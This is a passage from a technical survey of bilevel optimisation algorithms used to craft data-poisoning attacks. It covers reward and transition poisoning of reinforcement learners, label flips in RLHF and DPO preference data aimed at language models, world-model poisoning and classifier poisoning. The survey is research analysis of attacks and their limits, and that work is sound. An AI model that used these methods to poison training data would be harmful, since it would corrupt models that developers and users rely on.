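Here w stands for x and y together, G(w, s) is the gradient on sample s, and θ is between 0 and 1. Evaluating the same sample at the old and new points gives a low-noise estimate of how much the gradient has changed. SUSTAIN applies this technique to both the training gradient and the surrogate gradient.

The correction is reliable only if the gradient on each sample changes smoothly. Khanduri and colleagues therefore require the loss on every sample, not just the average loss, to satisfy the smoothness and strong convexity conditions. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters can meet these conditions, because each sample's loss can include the penalty. Linear regression without a penalty violates strong convexity, because the loss on a single data point is flat in most directions.

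### A running solution of the linear system

ALSET and SUSTAIN still estimate H⁻¹b from scratch at every iteration, using a random number of Hessian-vector products. SOBA, which Dagréou and co-authors published in 2022, keeps an approximate solution v from one iteration to the next. Like the conjugate gradient method, it minimises ½vᵀHv − bᵀv, but with one plain gradient step per iteration. Chen, Xiao and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization under Relaxed Smoothness Conditions*, write SOBA as three updates, with every derivative evaluated at xₖ and yₖ:

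1. yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − βₖ ∇_y g
2. vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − γₖ (Hvₖ − b)
3. xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − αₖ (a − Cvₖ)

Each iteration needs one product with H and one with C. No inverse appears, so sampled derivatives give unbiased estimates of all three directions.

Suppose we hold the running example at x = y = 1, start v at 0 and set γ to 0.25. Then v takes the values −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875, which are partial sums of the Neumann series, and converges to −1, where the gradient a − Cv is exact. SOBA adds one term per iteration and keeps the earlier ones, whereas the two-timescale method restarts the series after each change to the data.

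In the two-parameter model, an accurate v takes about 460 terms, which SOBA spreads over 460 iterations. H and b change during those iterations, so v lags behind its target, especially in flat directions.

If all three variables move, with β = γ = 0.4 and α = 0.2, the first iteration leaves x at 1 because v is still zero. After four iterations x is 1.525, close to the 1.546 that the earlier run reached in three iterations with the exact inverse. So in this example the attacker needs about one extra iteration if it doesn't invert H.

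SOBA needs ε^(−2) samples, but its proof requires Lipschitz second derivatives of f and Lipschitz third derivatives of g. Chen, Xiao and Balasubramanian doubted that these conditions were necessary, since the algorithm never uses third derivatives. Their variant, MA-SOBA, replaces the latest gradient estimate with a moving average,

hₖ₊₁ = (1 − θₖ)hₖ + θₖ(a − Cvₖ),

and moves x part of the way towards P_X(xₖ − τhₖ), where τ is a positive constant. This achieves ε^(−2) with only Lipschitz gradients of f and Lipschitz first and second derivatives of g. The average also converges to the true hypergradient, so an attacker can use it to decide when to stop.

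MA-SOBA also suits attacks because its theory allows a convex budget X and requires a bound on ∇_y f only at trained parameters, rather than at every possible parameter. In the running example with x in [0, 2], the slope y − 3 at the trained parameter lies between −2.5 and −1.5, so the example meets this condition, although it failed the stricter one in the two-timescale theory.

A further extension minimises the largest of n bilevel objectives. An attacker who doesn't know which of n models the victim will train could use it, but the bound on the number of samples it needs grows as n⁵. For the 24 networks in MetaPoison, n⁵ is about eight million.

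Chu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Provably Convergent Plug-and-Play Framework for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, generalise the single-loop design so that each variable can have its own gradient estimator. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Approximate Implicit Differentiation*, still consider the theory of single-loop methods much less developed than that of multi-loop methods.

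### Replacing second derivatives with a penalty

The methods so far all differentiate a backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues noted that the fastest training software often can't do this. A method that needs only gradients would run on ordinary training code.

Kwon, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, introduce such a method, F2SA. Let g*(x) be the lowest training loss for the data x. The condition that y is fully trained is then g(x, y) ≤ g*(x), and F2SA replaces this condition with a penalty:

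minimise f(x, y) + λ[g(x, y) − g*(x)].

The gradient in x seems to require the derivative of g*(x), and hence of the trained parameters. But if z is the minimiser of g, the chain rule gives

∇g*(x) = ∇_x g(x, z) + Jᵀ∇_y g(x, z),

and the last term is zero because the training loss has no slope at its minimum. The penalty gradient is therefore

∇_x f(x, y) + λ[∇_x g(x, y) − ∇_x g(x, z)],

where y minimises f + λg and z minimises g. In effect, the attacker trains two models on the same data, z as the victim would and y with an added pull towards the attacker's goal. The attacker then changes the data to make y fit better relative to z.

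At x = 1 in the running example, z is 1 and y is (3 + 2λ)/(1 + 2λ). The exact gradient is −1. The penalty gradient is −2λ/(1 + 2λ), which is −0.667 for λ = 1, −0.952 for λ = 10 and −0.995 for λ = 100.

The approximation works because y − z is about −v/λ when λ is large. The difference between the two training gradients is then about −Cv/λ, and multiplying by λ gives the missing term −Cv. Kwon and colleagues prove that the bias is at most a constant divided by λ. The constant contains a term proportional to 1/μ³, so the bound again becomes large when the training loss is nearly flat in some direction.

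### The price in noise

Raising λ reduces the bias but amplifies the noise. Suppose each of the two sampled training gradients has independent noise with standard deviation 0.1. With λ = 10, the noise in the penalty gradient has standard deviation 1.4, which is larger than the gradient itself in the running example. Raising λ also amplifies errors from incomplete training of y and z, since λ multiplies them too.

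F2SA therefore raises λ gradually, and it can run as a single loop with one step each on z, y and x. Balancing bias against noise best makes λ grow only as k^(1/7), so a tenfold increase takes 10 million iterations. Kwon and colleagues prove that F2SA needs on the order of ε^(−7/2) iterations when both objectives are noisy, ε^(−5/2) when only the attacker's is, and ε^(−3/2) without noise. Momentum improves the first two to ε^(−5/2) and ε^(−2). They acknowledge that these guarantees are no better than those of methods that use second derivatives, but report that F2SA can outperform such methods at data hypercleaning on MNIST.

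*Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles* (2023) reduces the count to ε^(−3) when both objectives are noisy, but returns to an inner loop. Hessian-vector methods achieve ε^(−2), which the paper attributes to their stronger assumptions that sampled Hessians are unbiased and have bounded variance.

Smoother problems allow a better approximation. In *Faster Gradient Methods for Highly-smooth Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) interpret the penalty gradient as a forward difference, which estimates a derivative from a point and one neighbour, here with step size 1/λ. A central difference uses a neighbour on each side and is more accurate. In the running example with λ = 10, it gives −1.0025 instead of −0.952. If the problem is smooth to order p in the parameters, differences of order p reduce the count to about ε^(−2−1/p).

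BOME, which Bo Liu and co-authors published in 2022, penalises the same gap but updates x and y together and recalculates λ at every step. It first estimates z by taking several training steps from the current y, then chooses the smallest λ for which the combined step closes the gap at a set rate.

In the running example at x = 1, with y just above 1, this choice increases x by about 0.8 and y by about 0.4 per unit of step size. The minimiser also moves half as far as x, so BOME moves along the line of trained models instead of leaving it and returning. Kwon and colleagues point out that BOME's theory covers only noiseless gradients and gives no guarantee for l itself.

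### A multiplier that stays bounded

The penalty method is exact only as λ goes to infinity. Gu, Wu and Yang (2026), in *SGHA*, avoid this by requiring the training gradient to be zero. They attach a vector of multipliers u to this condition, with one entry for each parameter, and work with the function

f(x, y) + uᵀ∇_y g(x, y).

At a solution, the slope in y is zero, so b + Hu = 0 and u = −H⁻¹b. This is SOBA's v with the opposite sign. The length of u is at most B_f/μ. At x = 1 in the running example, u is 1 and the gradient a + Cu is −1, with no bias.

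SGHA runs in a single loop. At each iteration, it moves x and y down this function and u up it, using the training gradient to update u. It approximates the products Hu and Cu with central differences of ordinary gradients. It also pulls x and y towards slow-moving averages of their past values, which steadies the opposing steps. For the analysis, Gu and colleagues restrict u to a bounded region and add a small penalty on its size, which introduces a controllable bias.

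Without noise, SGHA needs about ε^(−1) gradient evaluations, which matches the known lower bound. Gu and colleagues believe it is the first single-loop method to do so. With noise, it needs ε^(−3) samples, the same order as the best double-loop methods that use only gradients. The count falls to ε^(−2) if sampled training gradients at nearby points are close on average, because the two gradients in each central difference use the same sample and most of their noise then cancels.

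These results describe how the amount of computation scales, but the prescribed settings are unusable. Batch sizes have to grow as ε shrinks, and in the general noisy case the batch-size formula contains a factor of 2⁹⁸, about 3 × 10²⁹. The bound on the number of samples also grows as the 17th power of the condition number. Gu and colleagues leave improving this dependence as an open problem.

Gu and colleagues used tuned settings in their experiments instead. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 documents, SGHA chose a separate regularisation strength for each of 101,631 word features in a logistic regression. It reached a lower test loss and a higher accuracy than five other bilevel methods, including F2SA. In data hypercleaning on MNIST with 50%, 90% or 99% of the training labels corrupted, it gave the corrupted examples the lowest weights of any method. Both learners were linear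 with strongly convex losses, and the settings differed for each level of corruption, so the results provide little evidence about deep networks or untuned runs.

### Rare extreme gradients and unbounded smoothness

The guarantees so far assume that the noise has finite variance. Training large language models and reinforcement learning agents can produce heavy-tailed noise, where rare samples are so extreme that the variance may be infinite. Liu and Luo (2025), in *Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, assume only that the noise has a finite moment of order p, for some 1 < p ≤ 2.

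Their method uses the same penalty as F2SA but limits the effect of any single sample. The inner loop shortens every gradient whose length exceeds a threshold. The outer loop divides the gradient by its length, so each step on x is equally long. The sample count scales as ε^(−(2p − 1)/(p − 1)), which is ε^(−3) for p = 2 and ε^(−4) for p = 1.5. The method needs a nested loop, so this result doesn't show that a single-loop method can work under such noise.

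*Bilevel Optimization under Unbounded Smoothness* (2024) addresses a different restriction, the assumption that one Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the gradients change. Its algorithm is "nearly single loop".

### What an attacker would gain

The sample counts in the table apply when both objectives are noisy. The last column shows whether the theory covers a hard limit on the attacker's changes.

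| Method | Second derivatives | Samples | Convex budget X |
|---|---|---|---|
| STABLE | Full inverse of H | ε^(−2) | Yes |
| ALSET | Several products per iteration | ε^(−2) | No |
| SUSTAIN | Several products per iteration | ε^(−3/2) | No |
| SOBA | One product each with H and C | ε^(−2) | No |
| MA-SOBA | One product each with H and C | ε^(−2) | Yes |
| F2SA | None | ε^(−7/2), or ε^(−5/2) with momentum | No |
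| SGHA | None | ε^(−3), or ε^(−2) with smooth samples | No |

An attacker who uses a method without a budget has to rely on a penalty in f, which discourages large changes but doesn't forbid them.

Penalty methods have another difficulty when the attacker wants to raise a loss. The objective f is then minus that loss and usually curves downwards in y, so f + λg may have no minimum unless λ is large. Kwon and colleagues require λ to be at least twice the Lipschitz constant of ∇f divided by μ. If that constant is 1 and weak regularisation in training gives μ = 0.002, λ must be at least 1,000, which multiplies the noise in the training gradients by the same factor. Hypercleaning minimises a convex loss, so good results there don't show that F2SA would work for an indiscriminate attack.

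BOME's poisoning results appear below with the other experiments on classifiers. The tests of F2SA and SGHA described here were on benign tasks. The convergence guarantees for all the methods in the table require a strongly convex training loss, so the faster rates don't extend the theory to attacks on deep networks.

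## A reinforcement-learning experiment that uses the single-loop method

*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) applies the two-timescale method to an attack on a reinforcement learner, an agent that learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The attacker sits between the agent and its environment and alters the rewards and next states that the agent observes, so that the agent learns a policy the attacker has chosen. The agent keeps learning throughout the attack, so the attacker can't keep the data fixed while an inner loop finishes. The attacker also doesn't know how the environment responds to actions.

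### Rewards, Q-values and the Bellman equation

A Markov decision process describes an environment by a set of states, such as the cells of a maze, and a set of actions. An agent that takes action a in state s receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π specifies an action in each state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is below 1.

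The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π(s′)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. A policy is optimal if it picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, finds such a policy without knowing P. It keeps a table of estimates and, after each observed transition, moves the entry for (s, a) towards the reward plus γ times the best entry for s′.

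*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two states, A and B. The agent gets a reward of 1 for staying where it is and 0 for moving to the other state. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Moving once and then staying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent stays.

### Rewards that make the target policy optimal

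Ma and colleagues attack a learner that estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from a fixed batch of data and then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker knows the batch and may change any reward in it. From here on, π is the attacker's target policy, r̄ is the table of poisoned rewards, and q is the table of Q-values that the attacker plans for the agent to learn. If each state-action pair occurs once in the batch, the attacker's problem is to minimise the size of r̄ − r subject to

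q(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, π(s′)) for all s and a,

q(s, π(s)) ≥ q(s, a) + ε for all s and every a other than π(s).

The first constraint is the Bellman equation for the poisoned rewards. The second requires the target action's value to exceed that of every other action by at least ε > 0, which makes π the only optimal policy. Both constraints are linear when P is fixed, so the problem is convex and standard software finds its global optimum.

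A solution always exists, because exactly one table of rewards, r̄ = q − γ Σ P q, produces any given table q. The attacker can choose any q in which the target actions' values exceed those of the other actions by ε, then compute the rewards from this formula.

In the two-state example, suppose the attacker wants the agent always to move, with a gap of 1. If we measure an attack's size by the square root of the sum of squared changes to the rewards, the best attack has size 2. It swaps the rewards, so that staying gives 0 and moving gives 1. Moving then has a value of 10 and staying a value of 9. In a maze-like grid, Ma and colleagues diverted the agent onto a different path to its goal with an attack of size 2.64, while the original rewards measured 21.61 on the same scale. In a second grid, where the target path led to a different goal, the attack measured 0.38 and the original rewards 11.09.

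### Unknown transition probabilities

Li and colleagues keep this problem but let the attacker alter next states as well as rewards. When the environment moves the agent from s to s′, the attacker reports a different state with probability δ(s, a). They draw it uniformly from the states that action a can reach from s. The agent therefore experiences the transition probabilities

P_δ = (1 − δ)P + δU,

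where U is the uniform distribution over reachable states. The attacker must know which states are reachable but not how likely each one is. Li and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, because the attacker can learn the reachable states by watching the agent.

The restriction makes each altered transition look possible, but it also limits the attacker's influence. In the two-state example, every action has only one outcome, so replacing the next state changes nothing.

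The cost is now

½ Σ (r̄ − r)² + (ρ_δ/2) Σ δ²,

where the weight ρ_δ sets how strongly the attacker prefers changing rewards to changing transitions. Li and colleagues also replace the inequality for the value gap with a penalty,

(ρ/2) Σ max(0, q(s, a) + ε − q(s, π(s)))²,

and raise ρ during the run. A fixed ρ leaves the gap slightly too small. In the two-state example, the best attack with penalty ρ moves each reward by 2ρ/(1 + 2ρ) instead of 1. The resulting gap is 0.33 for ρ = 1, 0.90 for ρ = 10 and 0.99 for ρ = 100.

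### Why one next state is not enough

The Bellman equation remains as a constraint. Turning it into a penalty as well would add the square of

q(s, a) − r̄(s, a) − γ Σ P_δ(s′ | s, a) q(s′, π(s′)).

The attacker doesn't know P_δ, so it has to estimate the sum from observed next states. A single next state gives an unbiased estimate of the sum but a biased estimate of the square, because the mean of a square exceeds the square of the mean by the variance.

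Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 and leads with equal probability to a state with value 8 or one with value 12. With γ = 0.9, the correct Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which makes the Bellman error zero. But the error computed from one sample is 1.8 or −1.8, so its square is always 3.24. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that this surplus depends on the Q-values, so it can't be treated as a harmless constant. Minimising the sampled square would pull 8 and 12 towards each other, even though both are correct.

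Two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem. The product of the two errors would then be 3.24 or −3.24 with equal probability, so its mean would be zero, the correct value. But an agent exploring an environment gets only one next state per visit. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) still describes it as a central obstacle and notes that nobody can use logged data to build a simulator that would supply the second next state.

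*Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that the problem disappears in a deterministic environment, because a second sample would equal the first. Li and colleagues' maze has random transitions, so the problem applies there.

### The poisoned reward as the inner variable

Li and colleagues make the Bellman equation the solution of an inner problem. For given q and δ, they choose r̄ to minimise

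g = ½ Σ [r̄(s, a) − q(s, a) + γ Σ P_δ(s′ | s, a) q(s′, π(s′))]².

The minimum is zero, reached exactly at the reward table that corresponds to q. The outer problem chooses q and δ to minimise the cost plus the penalty on the value gap. In the report's general notation, x is the planned Q-values and replacement probabilities together, and y is the poisoned rewards.

Each poisoned reward appears in only one squared term, with coefficient 1, so the Hessian H is the identity matrix. The hypergradient a − CH⁻¹b becomes a − Cb, which requires no matrix inversion or truncated Neumann series. Setting H to the identity is exact here, although it was a crude approximation for neural networks.

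The reformulation keeps the product of two expectations but lets the attacker estimate them separately. Substituting the inner solution into the cost gives ½(q − γ Σ P_δ q − r)², which is again the square of an expectation. Its gradient multiplies b = r̄ − r, which contains one expectation, by C, which contains another. The attacker estimates the first from the stored value of r̄, which averages over many past transitions, and the second from the latest transition.

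In the example with next states worth 8 and 12, the two possible samples of q − γq(s′) are 2.8 and −0.8. A stored value that moves a small step towards each new sample stays close to the samples' mean of 1, which is the true reward. The attacker then correctly concludes that these Q-values require no change to the reward.

Zhu and Ying (2019) described this remedy before the attack, in *Borrowing From the Future*. Their two-timescale method tracks the Bellman error in the same way, and they show that it coincides with a primal-dual method, which attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Li and colleagues reject primal-dual methods because these methods introduce many extra variables. But if we eliminate r̄ from their problem and call the multiplier u, the best value of u is r̄ − r, and a gradient step on u is identical to their step on r̄. Both methods store one number per state-action pair,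 so the bilevel form does not need fewer variables.

### Three coupled updates

After each transition, the attacker knows the state s, the action a, the true reward r, the true next state s′ and the state z that they passed on to the agent, which may or may not be s′. They then make three updates:

1. r̄(s, a) ← r̄(s, a) − β [r̄(s, a) − q(s, a) + γ q(z, π(z))]
2. q(s, a) ← q(s, a) − α [r̄(s, a) − r + p], and q(z, π(z)) ← q(z, π(z)) + αγ [r̄(s, a) − r]
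3. δ(s, a) ← δ(s, a) − λ [γ (r̄(s, a) − r)(q(s′, π(s′)) − m) + ρ_δ δ(s, a)], cut back to the range from 0 to 1

Here p is the derivative of the penalty with respect to q(s, a), and m is the average of q(·, π(·)) over the states that the action can reach.

The first update moves the poisoned reward towards the value that fits the planned Q-values. The second changes the planned Q-values so that they need a smaller change in reward, while the penalty pushes the target action's Q-value above those of the other actions. The third raises δ when random replacement would reduce the change in reward.

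The two-state example has no randomness, so its first steps are easy to follow. Let β = 0.5, α = 0.1 and ρ = 1. The method starts with honest rewards and the Q-values of always moving, which are 0 for moving and 1 for staying. The Bellman equation holds, so the rewards don't change in the first iteration. The gap is 2 short of its target, so the penalty moves the planned Q-values to 0.2 and 0.8. The rewards change in the next iteration, when the poisoned reward for staying falls from 1 to 0.81 and the reward for moving rises from 0 to 0.01.

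The table relates this attack to the general method. Li and colleagues use α for the inner step, whereas Hong and colleagues' paper and this report use it for the outer step.

| General method | Li and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|
| Inner variable y | Poisoned rewards r̄ |
| Outer variable x | Planned Q-values q and replacement probabilities δ |
| Inner loss g | Squared error in the Bellman equation |
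| Hessian H | Identity matrix |
| Inner step β | α in their paper |
| Outer step α | β for q and λ for δ in their paper |
| Surrogate gradient | "Conjugate" gradient |
| Projection onto X | Keeping δ between 0 and 1 |

Their "conjugate" gradient is unrelated to the conjugate gradient method for solving linear systems.

### The maze

The test environment is a small maze. The reward is −1 for each move, −5 for entering a grey cell, and 10 for stepping down into the destination. Whatever action the agent takes, it stays in its current cell with probability 0.7. Without an attack, the agent goes right from cell (1, 1) and avoids the grey cells. Under the attacker's target policy, it goes down instead, through the grey cells.

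The agent used Q-learning with γ = 0.9. Li and colleagues set the value gap to 1.0 and the transition weight ρ_δ to 2.0, and ran the attack five times. The agent learned to go down at (1, 1), its Q-values converged to the attacker's planned values, and the gap at that cell reached 1.0. The attacker achieved this mainly by raising the reward for going down and lowering the reward for going right.

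They also varied ρ_δ. A higher weight led to fewer replaced states and a larger change in the reward, as they show for moving down at (1, 1). We would expect this trade-off from the cost function, so the result is a check that the algorithm responds to its objective.

The experiment mostly tests reward poisoning, because replacing next states can't have had much effect in this maze. A move that isn't blocked by a wall has two reachable outcomes, the current cell and the neighbouring one. Uniform replacement can therefore only reduce the chance of staying put from 0.7 towards 0.5, which makes moves succeed more often.

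### An easy inner problem and a harder outer one

Solving the inner problem in this experiment gives rewards that are consistent with a set of Q-values. Unlike the inner problem in the attacks on classifiers, it doesn't include the victim's training. The attacker designs an environment in which the target policy is optimal and relies on the agent to find that policy, so the attacker doesn't need to know the agent's algorithm. This setup also means that the experiment doesn't test whether a single-loop method can follow a learner's parameters through a difficult training problem.

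In this tabular design, the Bellman equation has a unique solution when the discount factor is below 1, so a new agent that learns optimally in the final poisoned environment should reach the same policy as the first agent. An agent that approximates Q-values with a neural network may reach a different policy.

The inner problem satisfies the strong convexity condition of Hong and colleagues' theorem with the best possible constants, μ = L_g = 1. The outer problem is much worse conditioned. Raising every planned Q-value by the same amount t changes each poisoned reward by only (1 − γ)t and leaves all gaps unchanged. With γ = 0.9, the attacker's objective has a curvature of 0.01 in this direction. Where the gap is too small, the penalty adds a curvature of at least 2ρ in another direction. The condition number of the outer problem is then at least 200ρ and grows as the attacker raises ρ.

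The theorem also doesn't cover the growing penalty, because it assumes a fixed objective with a fixed Lipschitz constant. In the two-state example, the outer step has to stay below about 1/ρ, or the Q-values start to oscillate. Proving convergence would require coordinating the growth of ρ with the decrease of three step sizes. It would also require bounds on q and r̄, because C and b can otherwise grow without limit. Li and colleagues leave convergence to future work.

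The algorithm also differs from the theory in a subtler way. Hong and colleagues require the bias of the outer gradient estimate to stay within a limit, conditional on the result of the inner step. But the first two updates use the same next state z, so the new r̄ is correlated with the sample that multiplies it.

The states worth 8 and 12 serve as an example again, with r̄ starting at its correct value of 1 and β = 0.1. If z is the state worth 8, the first update raises r̄ to 1.18, and the second then raises that state's Q-value. If z is the state worth 12, r̄ falls to 0.82 and the Q-value falls. The two Q-values should not change, but they move towards each other. The error is β times the error from using one sample for both expectations, so it vanishes only as β goes to zero, unless the second update uses a fresh transition.

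The attacker also gets unusually good data in this test, because the environment produces one transition for every state and action at every iteration. A real agent visits the states along its current path often and other states rarely, so the attacker would get few samples for many of the rewards they need to set. The algorithm can run on such uneven data, but the maze test doesn't show how well it would perform.

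The attack is also hard to scale, because it stores a reward, a Q-value and a replacement probability for every state-action pair. Zhu and Ying explain that for continuous states, a function must replace the table of tracked errors. If that function is a neural network, the inner problem is no longer well behaved. Their proposal builds an approximate second sample by adding the agent's next movement to its current state. This requires transition probabilities that vary slowly from state to state, a condition that walls in a maze would violate.

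So the maze test shows that the updates can work together on a small, fully sampled problem. It gives no evidence that the resulting attack has a low cost, because Li and colleagues don't compare the attack with one from another method or with the exact optimum, which is easy to compute for reward changes once P is known.

### Attackers who know the environment

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study an attacker who knows the rewards and transition probabilities and may alter either. The agent maximises its average reward per step instead of a discounted total, and the attacker wants the target policy's average reward to exceed that of every other policy by ε.

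With 100 states and two actions, there are about 10³⁰ policies other than the target policy. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the 100 that differ from the target in a single state. Choosing how to change the rewards is then a convex problem that always has a solution. They solved it in about 0.01 seconds for four states and 0.8 seconds for 100.

Changing transitions is harder because the new probabilities alter how often the agent visits each state, which makes the problem non-convex in general. A solution may also not exist. For example, if every action in every state has the same reward, no change in transitions can make one policy better than another. In a test with four states in a row, attacks on transitions became infeasible when the required margin exceeded 0.85, while attacks on rewards always succeeded.

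Rakhsha and colleagues also consider an agent that learns during the attack. The attacker is penalised for every observation they alter, so an attack that changes the rewards of target actions keeps incurring penalties even after the agent has learned the target policy. Rakhsha and colleagues avoid this by altering only what happens after other actions. In Ma and colleagues' two-state example, the attacker can leave the reward for moving at 0 and lower the reward for staying from 1 to −1. This is a larger change to the table (2.83 instead of 2), but the attacker alters nothing once the agent always moves.

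Li and colleagues measure the size of the attacker's changes over the whole table. In the maze, their attacker raises the reward for a target action and would have to keep doing so indefinitely. Restricting their method to non-target actions would fix this but require larger changes elsewhere.

Rakhsha and colleagues bound how often an agent in a fixed poisoned environment departs from the target policy. The bound depends on the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses while learning. If regret grows more slowly than time, the share of actions that depart from the target policy goes to zero. Li and colleagues' attacker keeps changing the environment, so this guarantee doesn't apply until the changes stop. A longer follow-up, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), also covers both kinds of change and concludes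 that an attacker can teach any target policy under mild conditions.

### Learners trained on human preferences

More recent work considers learners trained on human comparisons instead of numerical rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two responses they prefer, a reward function learns to predict their choices, and a policy learns to maximise that reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward function. Developers use both methods to train language models.

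In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) ask how many comparisons an attacker must add to make the learner adopt a target policy, up to a small error. Their constraint contains the minimiser of the victim's actual training loss, which is a logistic loss plus a quadratic penalty. The inner problem is therefore the victim's training, as in the attacks on classifiers, and it is strongly convex.

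The derived bounds on the required number of comparisons suggest that DPO is more resistant than RLHF when the target is far from the reference policy, which is the policy that training starts from and is designed to stay near. The analysis assumes that the attacker can produce a pair of responses with any desired difference in their features, which is a strong assumption for real text.

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who can only flip existing preference labels. They study DPO with log-linear policies, where the log-probability of a response is a linear function of its features, up to a normalising constant. In this case, the nested problem reduces to a single-level one.

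Suppose a comparison has label o, either 1 or −1, and the two responses differ in their features by the vector v. With temperature parameter τ and margin s, the comparison contributes −oτσ(−os)v to the training gradient, where σ is the logistic function. Flipping the label changes this contribution to oτσ(os)v. Since σ(s) + σ(−s) = 1, the flip adds oτv to the gradient, whatever the current parameters are.

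Let G be the gradient of the clean training loss at the attacker's target parameters. The attacker must find a set of flips whose fixed shifts to the gradient add up to −G. The training gradient is then zero at the target, and strong convexity guarantees that training ends there. If a gradient of length e remains, the trained parameters lie within e/m of the target, where m is the smallest curvature.

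Finding the best set of flips is NP-hard in general, but the formula gives a simple lower limit on the number of flips needed. The features have length at most 1, so each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2τ. With τ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. Yang and colleagues also developed two approximate search methods and tested them on synthetic data and the Stanford Human Preferences data set. The methods' success depended heavily on the geometry of the shifts, and the greedy method did much better when the shifts were less alike.

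For a neural network, the shift depends on the current parameters, so this shortcut doesn't apply. *DPOison-VL* (2026), which attacks models that process both images and text, instead ranks candidate comparisons by the first-order effect of one gradient step on the model's preference. This is much simpler than solving a bilevel problem, but it doesn't account for how the rest of training would change.

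### World models

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state, and use it to plan. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack on such an agent that alters a limited share of the recorded next states used to update its model. The altered data change the world model, which changes the policy and therefore the reward in the real environment. The attacker wants to lower that reward while keeping the model's predictions close to the truth.

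Hu and colleagues call the direct problem intractable and split it in two. They first search for a harmful world model, treating the agent's choice of policy as the inner problem. Their method is similar to BOME and takes several policy-improvement steps before each joint update of the world model and the policy. They then alter the data so that the training gradient points towards that world model. This second stage therefore uses only the initial direction of training in place of the whole run's response to the altered data.

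On several simulated control tasks, the attack greatly reduced performance and evaded the defences tested, none of which adapted to it. The main experiments assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture, initial weights and training loss. The inner problem is the agent's policy optimisation, which is non-convex, so the guarantees that require a strongly convex inner problem don't apply.

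## Experiments on classifiers, and comparison with simpler attacks

Researchers usually test an attack on a classifier in two stages. First, they optimise the poison against a model that they train alongside it. Then, in the retraining test, they discard that model, train a new one from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together, and measure its accuracy on separate test images. The retraining test imitates a real victim, who starts from fresh weights and trains only on the final data.

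Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, turned the two stages into a fixed protocol. They train a classifier on clean data and record its test accuracy. After the attack, they train another classifier on the poisoned data with the same settings, and measure the attack's effect as the difference in accuracy. The settings must match because a model that trains for fewer steps underfits, and its extra errors would look like damage from the poison. All the accuracy drops below are in percentage points and come from newly trained models.

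### Why success in the first stage may not last

One reason to distrust the model from the first stage is that it may underfit, since it often gets only a few training steps between changes to the poison. It may also retain traces of earlier versions of the poison, as in the distillation experiments of Vicol and colleagues. And the attacker has fitted the poison to one set of starting weights, but the victim will use another.

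The second of these worries mattered little in Lu and colleagues' setting. Their attack normally lets the classifier continue from its last parameters when the poison changes. They compared this with a version that restarts each time from the weights learned on clean data. After retraining, the continuing version had lowered the accuracy of a small neural network on MNIST by 1.50 points and the restarting version by 1.27. For a convolutional network, the drops were 1.11 and 0.80. The differences were probably small because about 97% of the training data were clean and fixed.

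He, Xu and colleagues (2023) address the remaining uncertainty about the victim's parameters in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*. They assume that retraining may end at y*(x) + v instead of y*(x), where v is a shift of length at most ρ, and optimise the poison for the worst such shift:

minimise over x the maximum of f(x, y*(x) + v) over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ.

The worst small shift is in the direction of b, the gradient of f with respect to the parameters, and raises the objective by about ρ‖b‖. The attacker therefore favours poison for which small changes in the trained model make little difference. The attacker approximates v with one gradient step on the parameters, then updates the poison as usual at the shifted parameters.

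In the running example with ρ = 0.5, the best choice of x rises from 3 to 3.5. If the learner then returns an estimate 0.5 lower than the attacker expected, the attacker's objective is 1.56, compared with 1.63 at x = 3. This protection makes the objective slightly worse, 1.06 instead of 1, if the learner returns exactly what the attacker expected.

He and colleagues report that the change strengthens targeted, backdoor and indiscriminate attacks. But it directly protects the poison only against small shifts in the network's parameters. Two networks that start from different random weights usually end far apart, so the method relies on the poison tolerating large shifts as well as small ones. MetaPoison handles different starting weights more directly by using a group of 24 networks, but the attacker has to train all of them.

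### Total gradient descent ascent

Lu and colleagues used their protocol to test an indiscriminate attack of their own, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). Here f is minus the loss on clean validation data. The poison affects f only through the trained parameters, which makes a zero and leaves −CH⁻¹b as the hypergradient. Each round consists of the updates

x ← x + αCH⁻¹b, and then y ← y − β∇_y g,

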